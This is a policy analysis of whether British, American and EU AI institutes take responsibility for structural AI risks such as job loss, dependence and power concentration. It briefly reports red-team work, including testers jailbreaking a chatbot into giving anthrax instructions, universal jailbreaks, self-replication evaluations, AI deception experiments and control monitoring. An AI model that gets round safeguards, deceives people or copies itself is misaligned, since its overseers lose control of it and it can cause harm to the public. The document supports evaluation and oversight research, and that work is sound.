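# Who Is Responsible for AI's Structural Risks When Government Institutes Test Only for Security?

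## Structural risks, security testing and what it means to own a risk

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to examine advanced AI models for dangers to the public. Britain's opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has a smaller one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside the Commerce Department. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Their best-known work is capability and misuse testing, which measures what a model can do and how far it could help someone cause harm. They usually test a model shortly before or after its release.

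Structural risks are harms that arise from how AI changes incentives, institutions and dependencies, without any one user misusing a system or any one system failing. For example, employers might stop hiring juniors, officials might lose the habit of checking what a chatbot tells them, and a handful of companies might end up with most of the economic power. These harms would result from many systems and many ordinary decisions. Even when an institute tests models very well, it can remain unclear who in government, if anyone, is responsible for these harms.

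### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of a separate structural category in their essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and argued that this left out a great deal.

Misuse means that a person uses AI to do wrong, as when a fraudster fakes a voice to trick someone out of money. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian. Structural harm can occur without either. If AI makes it steadily cheaper for firms to replace workers with software, people lose their livelihoods although every system does exactly what its buyer wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast,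 all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so widened the war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

The distinction matters for policy because it changes what a government would have to fix. Taking away the fraudster's access, or making the car's engineers more careful, removes much of the risk. In a structural case, changing one actor's behaviour leaves the risk roughly where it was, since an employer who declines to automate may lose business to a rival who does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

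In practice the categories overlap, and an accident can have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Many harms mix malice, carelessness and bad incentives, and nobody has a rule for deciding which matters most. The structural category is still useful for picking out harms that would remain if every user meant well and every model worked.

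### How a capability or misuse test works

Evaluators start from a threat scenario, for example a person without scientific training who wants to produce a dangerous virus. They need the scenario because a model's high score on a biology exam is not dangerous in itself. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares the route to harm to a ladder. Each would-be attacker already has some of the rungs, and the evaluator has to find out which ones the model adds and which are still missing.

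Testers won't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they next choose tasks that stand in for the scenario. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes several kinds. AISI has more than 280 open questions each for chemistry and biology. It also asks models to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph of, say, a contaminated petri dish. Diagnosis matters because a lack of practical skill is one of the main things that stops novices, a point that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also makes. For cyberattacks, AISI builds a network of computers that mimics a target and counts how many stages of an attack a model can complete.

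Evaluators then run the model on each task and score the results. AISI normally runs each task ten times. A protocol gets a mark out of ten, and a mark below five means it lacks an essential component. AISI has checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Its staff also attack the safeguards that developers build to make models refuse harmful requests. In one session that journalists watched, four testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax.

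A model's test score is hard to interpret as a measure of risk without a comparison. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and the best models now do better. A more informative comparison is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, the step of producing live virus from genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 in 100 of the internet group had succeeded (an illustrative figure), odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54 in 100 with the model.

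Results depend heavily on the choice of task. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site published in February 2026, in which 153 people with minimal experience of biology tried laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, it suggests that a feasible protocol does not readily lead to a working experiment. AISI says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has published fewer details of those studies.

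Finally, the evaluators send their findings to the developer and the government. This can lead to repairs. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. An expert needed ten minutes to find one that worked for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. Several companies had added further layers of protection in the meantime, but AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

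### Why this procedure misses society-wide effects

An uplift study measures what changes for one person who gets the model while everyone else's circumstances stay the same. It assumes that giving the model to one participant doesn't affect the others, which statisticians call "no interference". Structural effects are cases where that assumption fails. Suppose a hundred people apply for the same ten jobs. If half of them get an AI writing assistant, they may well get more interviews than the other half. If all hundred get it, the advantage disappears because there are still only ten jobs. If the employer then uses similar software to do the junior work, there may be only six. Even a flawless trial that gave the assistant to half the applicants would not have predicted either result.

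Another difficulty is that a test lasts hours or weeks, while a profession may take a decade to lose a skill. By then nearly everyone uses AI, and the few who do not are unusual in other ways, so they make a poor comparison group. The effect also does not come from one particular model. People who rely on AI for advice move between products, and if one were withdrawn, its users would switch to another. Every model on the market could pass its tests while their combined effect was harmful.

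Another problem is that a misuse test counts a result as bad only when the model helps with something almost everyone agrees is wrong. A model that does an accountant's work accurately and cheaply produces no bad result by this standard, yet accountants lose work because it performs well.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges part of this limit. It says its research on society deals with impacts tied closely to advances in capability, rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". It also warns that its tests do not capture everything that shapes a model's impact in the real world. Other methods can capture more. For example, AISI has classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new releases increasingly let the agents carry out transactions as well as read data. This method tracks how people deploy AI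 over time, and is closer to official statistics than to a laboratory test.

### Four structural effects

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours, hiring or wages because AI does work that people used to do. It can happen without dismissals, as when a firm stops recruiting graduates because AI does their work. Redundancy figures don't include this kind of displacement.

Epistemic dependence is reliance on AI for information and judgement to the point where people or institutions can no longer check its output or do without it. A hospital is dependent in this sense if nobody there could reach a diagnosis without a model, but a doctor who uses a model heavily and could still reach the diagnosis alone is not.

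Power concentration occurs when the few who own or command advanced AI hold a growing share of economic or political control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that AI could bring increasing returns to scale, so that the largest companies gain the most and markets drift towards monopoly.

Gradual loss of oversight is the slow decline of people's practical ability to understand, check and reverse decisions that AI systems make or prepare. An official may still have the formal authority to sign each decision but lack the time or knowledge to refuse one. Some researchers fear that this could end in humanity's "gradual disempowerment". Gradual loss of oversight differs from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it. Evaluators can test a model for abilities that loss of control would require. On 11 AISI tasks related to self-replication, the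 best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Evaluators cannot run a benchmark like that to detect gradual loss of oversight, such as when a ministry's staff get used to approving whatever the software proposes.

### What it means to own a risk

Deciding whether anyone is responsible for these effects requires a standard. The one below is this reference's own tool and has no legal or official status. A public body owns a risk if the answer to all five questions is yes:

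1. Is the risk in the body's remit?
2. Can the body get the data it needs to see the risk?
3. Does it have the staff and money to study the risk?
4. Must it report what it finds?
5. Do its findings reach someone with the power to act?

The fourth question includes the word "must" because a body that publishes by choice can stop. CAISSI stopped publishing in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Partial ownership is common. One body may have the remit while another holds the data, or a well-funded team may write good reports for ministers who cannot act on them.

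### A baseline: AI and biological weapons in Britain

The danger that AI helps someone make a biological weapon is an example of a security risk with fairly strong ownership in Britain.

The AI Security Institute's remit clearly covers biological misuse, which it lists among the risks it evaluates. The wider government has had a Biological Security Strategy since 2023. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) include work to reduce the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons among the strategy's successes so far.

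AISI is weaker on data, which it can get only while developers and the US government allow it. *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes AISI's access to models as "voluntary collaboration" with developers. In 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. AISI had resumed its tests by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

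AISI is well resourced by the standards of the field, with about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

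On reporting, the answer is a qualified yes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes research, but its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for its first two years it shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies. The government has also issued two progress reports on the biological strategy, the second covering the year to July 2026. These look like settled practice, but AISI has no legislative framework behind it, so its reporting seems to rest more on policy and habit than on legal duty.

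The findings do reach powerful people. AISI works with the national security agencies. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister, wrote the foreword to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet, as he noted in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). These ministers can fund laboratories, direct preparations for an outbreak and propose new laws.

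*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop unsafe development. The MPs want a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying that the government's October 2026 plans contained "no new regulatory power".

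Britain thus has an owner for this risk by most criteria, though with real weaknesses in access, reporting and powers. It would be unreasonable to set a higher standard for owning the structural risks.

Even a strong owner may be able to study a risk but not reduce it. When AISI's testers find a way past a model's safeguards, they depend on the developer to fix the flaw, but they know whom to tell, and the developer can retrain the model or add a filter. A government economist who finds that AI has cut graduate hiring has no equivalent person to tell. Any remedy would probably lie in tax, training or competition policy, and the responsible departments may have no duty to respond.

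## What the British and American testing institutes cover and leave out

The remit of a government's AI institute determines whether it could take up a finding about graduate hiring. Ministers in Britain and the United States now describe their testing institutes mainly in terms of national security, which suggests a security-only mandate, a remit limited to threats such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, crime and hostile states. That description fits the American institute well but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) less well, because AISI's research plans include some effects on society that can occur without an attacker. The evidence for both remits comes from letters, press statements and web pages, which are not always consistent.

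### Britain's change from safety to security

Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister in 2023, said it would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would narrow its focus and become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also set up a criminal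 misuse team inside AISI to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Almost all the partners he listed work on defence, policing or security, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle allowed for one danger that does not come from an attacker, which is loss of control. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said the government must consider risks that come from the models themselves.

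Kyle told Onwurah that AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech" because his own department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was already addressing them. He pointed to DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and to its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not name any other public body that would take these issues on. By the five questions for owning a risk, bias therefore had a programme but no named body with a duty to report on it. Freedom of speech had no such body either, and neither piece of DSIT work is obviously about it.

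Kyle didn't mention job losses, dependence on AI, concentrated power or the gradual loss of oversight, either as part of AISI's remit or as another body's responsibility.

DSIT also played down how much had changed. A spokesperson told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", and Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change". The spokesperson's claim seems to conflict with Sunak's statement, which put bias first among his examples. Both could be true if Sunak was describing an ambition and the institute then spent little time on it. In that case, the government dropped a public commitment but not much research. That still matters, because outsiders can hold a minister to a public commitment.

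Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit removal of bias from the institute's remit. He warned that a pared-back approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped examining what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms.

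These objections are mostly about bias and transparency, which are not the clearest examples of structural risk. Evaluators can test a model for bias, for example by giving it pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Even if AISI added bias back to its remit, it would still not be monitoring employment or market power. Birtwistle's question about who has a plan for the wider harms applies at least as much to these structural effects.

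### What AISI's research agenda includes

AISI's own plans are broader than the minister's letter. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in 2025 under the new name, sets out six risk domains:

- Cyber misuse
- Dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone build a weapon
- Criminal misuse
- Autonomous systems
- Societal resilience
- Human influence

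The first three domains fit a security-only mandate exactly. The autonomous systems domain covers loss of control, and AISI has built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The last two domains go beyond security in the usual sense.

AISI defines societal resilience as work on risks that emerge as advanced AI systems "are deployed widely and interact with economic and societal structures". This is close to the definition of structural risk. The AI Security Institute lists several examples that it plans to model:

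- widespread overreliance on AI
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact
- harm to health or security from unreliable answers
- threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market
- risks to critical infrastructure that has AI built into it
- the effects of AI-generated content on a mass scale

The methods also differ from those of a misuse test. Researchers would collect data on how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI. They would also conduct interviews and case studies, and observe people in workplaces and elsewhere. AISI's study of the tools that connect AI agents to financial services is an example of this kind of tracking.

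Human influence covers the use of AI to "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence" people. AISI mainly studies it through laboratory experiments with human volunteers. In one, a human or a chatbot plays a detective who must work out another player's gender by chatting with them. The other player is told either to tell the truth or to lie. Repeated rounds measure how well the chatbot reads and deceives people. AISI also studies one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle influence for commercial or political ends. It plans to examine whether people who take advice from AI on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

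Much of this work still has a security purpose. AISI describes the behaviour in the detective game as a critical step in events that could lead to loss of control, and it wants to apply its expertise on influence to fraud and cyberattacks that depend on tricking people. Like uplift studies, the experiments measure one person at a time, so they cannot show what happens to public debate when most of the country consults the same few chatbots. Surveys come somewhat closer to showing this. In one, AISI asked more than a thousand people about human-like chatbots, and most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human and should avoid expressing emotions.

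Another part of the agenda is relevant to the gradual loss of oversight. AISI's Control team works on methods for controlling an AI system even if it pursues goals its operators did not intend. Most of its research uses other AI models as monitors, but AISI is also interested in how well people monitor AI, for instance when a programmer reviews AI-written code. It may study how the reviewer's skills, tools and available time affect the result. Such a study could show the conditions under which human checking fails, but not how common those conditions are in hospitals or ministries.

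### What AISI's criteria filter out

AISI's published criteria show roughly what it leaves out. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, so a risk can meet this criterion without any connection to national security. AISI also looks for risks that the most advanced capabilities make much worse, and for problems that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to solve.

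The emphasis on advanced capabilities could exclude a good deal of structural harm. For example, if a publisher replaced its junior copywriters with a cheap, two-year-old model, their job losses would not depend on frontier AI. The preference for solutions that a research organisation can deliver also leaves out remedies in tax or competition policy.

The Societal Resilience team has narrowed its choice further. In the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team explains that it prioritises serious harms from current and near-term systems, and those it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". It started with four priorities:

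1. Critical overreliance, meaning overdependence on AI for critical decisions such as those that keep energy grids, supply chains and telephone networks running.
2. Emotional dependence on AI companions and similar products, especially among young people.
3. Fraud and other crime.
4. Instability in the financial system as AI agents make connected decisions.

The labour market is not among them. The team says only that it is "interested in monitoring" AI's effects on jobs and on the information people receive, along with the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice. AISI therefore treats labour displacement as a secondary concern.

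The feasibility test is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that happen at a definite time, such as a market crash, because investigators can trace their causes more easily than those of a slow loss of skill. For example, the team would prioritise overreliance on AI if it left engineers unable to run a power grid without it, but if a generation of pupils never learned to check an argument for themselves, that would fall under the team's general interest in education.

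Power concentration doesn't appear in either document. AISI's closest concern is subtle influence for political or commercial ends, which is about what a powerful company might do to its users rather than how it became so powerful. AISI cautions that it cannot publish the full scope of its research because some of it is sensitive. The unpublished research seems unlikely to cover competition between AI companies, but the topic's absence from the published plans doesn't quite prove that nobody is studying it.

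These plans may also be out of date. AISI calls its agenda a "snapshot in time", describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 and says its list of risks may change. The plans are good evidence of what AISI meant to do in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the Societal Resilience and Human Influence teams still publish or have the same staff and priorities in late 2026. No law requires either line of research, so AISI's leaders or a minister could end it with an internal decision.

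If the teams find something, AISI acts on it mainly by informing government decision-makers, helping to write international standards, and working with AI developers to fix problems in their models. Only the first is much use for an effect such as a fall in graduate hiring.

### The systemic safety grants

AISI has also paid other researchers to study risks to society. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects with seed grants of up to £200,000 each. "Systemic" in the grants' name refers to the social systems and infrastructure that are adopting AI, and is unrelated to the legal term "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act.

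More than 300 universities, businesses and non-profits applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

Several of the projects concern structural effects fairly directly, since they bear on whether people keep the ability to check what AI does. In the theme on protecting workers, researchers study how automation affects operators' skills, develop training on AI risks for union workers and assess the risks when local councils use AI in their decisions. A project at the company Newton's Tree concerns oversight of language models in clinics. At Ulster University, legal and computing researchers are studying the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate and learn from incidents that affect whole systems.

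Other projects are further from the subject, such as Imperial College London's work on confidential computing and Coventry University's study of synthetic data for self-driving cars. No project title mentions employment levels, wages or the market power of AI companies. The projects about workers look at how people can work safely alongside AI rather than how many of them will have jobs.

The funding is also small. Twenty grants of £200,000 come to at most £4 million, about 1% of the £360 million the government has committed to the AI Security Institute. The institute expected results over the following 12 months, which is long enough to develop a training course or a method of investigation but too short to follow a slow loss of skill.

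### From CAISI to CAISSI

The American institute has changed its name twice, though its work has changed less. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

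Lutnick presented this as a complete break from earlier policy. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. But he still wanted AI systems to meet national security standards. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, judged at the time that the centre's primary role was "more or less the same".

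The second change followed from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The Commerce Department cites the order on its *Super Intelligence* page and says it is updating its communications to match. CAISI took its present name, CAISSI, apparently within two weeks, since Reuters used the new name on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

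For now, the order defines super intelligence as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISSI's work therefore includes existing AI, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### What CAISSI's remit covers

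Lutnick's list of tasks from 2025 is nearly identical to the current one in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Apart from small changes in the description of NIST's internal arrangements, the main difference is that "SI" has replaced "AI". CAISSI is to:

- serve as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research
- develop guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards
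- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and foreign systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in the systems of adversaries
- work with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments
- represent American interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

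The most important phrase for structural risks in CAISI's evaluation instructions is the direction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, but all three examples involve an attack, and the same passage limits the evaluations to capabilities that may pose risks to national security. The word "demonstrable" narrows the scope further, because evaluators cannot watch a model erode a profession the way they can watch it find a software flaw.

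Two of the tasks concern society more broadly, but only where a foreign country is involved. One covers the adoption of foreign AI systems and competition between nations. If a single American company supplied the whole country, that would raise no concern under this task and might even count as a success. CAISI's work on foreign influence covers what Chinese models tell their users, but not whether Americans rely too heavily on American chatbots.

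CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation could even discourage attention to structural risks. If another government restricted the use of AI in hiring to protect workers, its remit would give CAISI a reason to object on behalf of American companies but no instruction to study whether the restriction worked.

Trump's later orders have kept to security. He called for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to need special handling, and NIST takes part only through consultation with the commerce secretary. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out using this part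 of the order to create a compulsory licence. He did not provide for studying effects on jobs, knowledge or the distribution of power.

### Agreements, staff and publication

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with the companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated earlier ones to match Lutnick's directions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Government evaluators can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

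The agreements gave the centre more access but did not broaden what it covers. They provide for tests in classified settings and bring in a group of experts on AI and national security from across the government.

The centre is also small, and its leadership keeps changing. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its director Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. A director who wanted to study society-wide effects would have had little time or money to begin.

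In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a danger in the administration now treating model safety as a national security matter, because officials can then make decisions in secret and pay less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Both views may be right, since the centre's findings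 could reach more powerful people while the public learns less about them.

Publication has already suffered, but the evidence is mixed on whether the centre has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press stated. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's latest executive order. Yet NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) also cited a joint British and American evaluation in July of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

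Khanna's main complaint concerned the centre's work on Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to examine whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. According to press reports, the centre had stopped publishing them. If so, it stopped releasing the small part of its work that dealt with what people learn from AI, while still releasing some of its findings on cyberattacks.

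Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally obliged to act on CAISI's findings. The centre can therefore take only limited responsibility even for the security risks in its remit.

Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI risks. Its reported subjects include civil liberties as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its vice chairs. That is somewhat broader than CAISSI's remit, but the article does not mention employment, and the force is also to consider the consequences of excessive regulation. The force is temporary, so unless Trump extends its work, it could identify a slow-moving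 risk but not monitor it over time.

### NIST's consortium and its group on risks and impacts

The strongest sign of wider interest at NIST is a 2023 notice about its research consortium, rather than anything in CAISI's list of tasks. The notice set up the consortium, in which companies, universities and other organisations help NIST work out how to measure AI. NIST wrote in the notice, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that AI was having significant impacts on society and "all sectors of the economy", and that the "societal benefits and risks" needed much closer examination.

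In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and focused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST also announced six task groups, which work on draft testing standards, evaluation methods, documentation, the flaws of language models used in intelligence analysis, chemical and biological security, and assessing AI's risks and impacts.

Only the group on risks and impacts could matter here. It will help build a tool kit for NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST also invites members to contribute expertise in workforce skills, psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits) and economic analysis. People with those skills could, in principle, design good measures of displacement or dependence.

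Someone would still have to use the tool kit year after year and report the results, and NIST has not given the consortium that job. The consortium has also made slow progress in public. It grew to more than 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May that NIST had shared no records of its meetings or accomplishments. NIST did not expect the work to resume in earnest until August 2026.

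According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a set statement and asks them to clear any opinion article with the agency first. An economist in the group who found something alarming about jobs could advise NIST, but would have trouble presenting the finding to the public as the consortium's work.

### The four effects in the two remits

In the table, "named" means the institute lists the effect in its published plans, even as a low priority. "Partly covered" means some of the institute's research bears on the effect but doesn't address it as a whole. The American column covers only CAISI and excludes the consortium, which belongs to NIST more broadly.

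| Effect | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | Named, as a threat to economic stability, but outside the Societal Resilience team's four priorities | Absent |
| Epistemic dependence | Named, as widespread overreliance, with priority for critical decisions such as running energy grids | Absent; the work on foreign influence concerns adversaries' models, not reliance on AI |
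| Power concentration | Absent | Absent; the work on competition compares countries, not companies |
| Gradual loss of oversight | Partly covered, through work on critical overreliance, an interest in how well human reviewers perform and some of the grants | Absent |

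## The European AI Office and its definition of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Office has a broader legal remit than AISI or CAISI. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", a legal term that includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. That definition could cover all four structural effects. However, the Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act makes it compulsory to address only four risks, and none of them is one of the structural effects.

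### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, as the models behind ChatGPT do, and its "provider" is the company that develops it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Article 3(65) of the Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
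2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the many products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

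The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes or to "public and economic security" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*). Mass unemployment could plausibly count as harm to economic security, although the preamble doesn't mention jobs.

The condition that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities could exclude job losses caused by cheap, older models, much as AISI's criteria could. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from a digital rights group, argues that reading this condition strictly is a mistake. It points out that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, so a very popular model can make an old problem much worse. It also cites research in which a risk to rights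 grew with capability: larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter took the opposite view, urging the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. Their statement appears with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the computing threshold. Their concern is reasonable for a small regulator. But dependence on AI and job losses probably depend at least as much on how many people use a model as on whether it is the most advanced one, so their reading would leave much of both outside the law.

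### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's development, release and use, so it extends well beyond laboratory testing. A company that took it literally would have to study what happens once millions of people rely on its product.

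### What companies must assess and what they must only consider

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states among the Code's objectives that even full adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

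Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** helping someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
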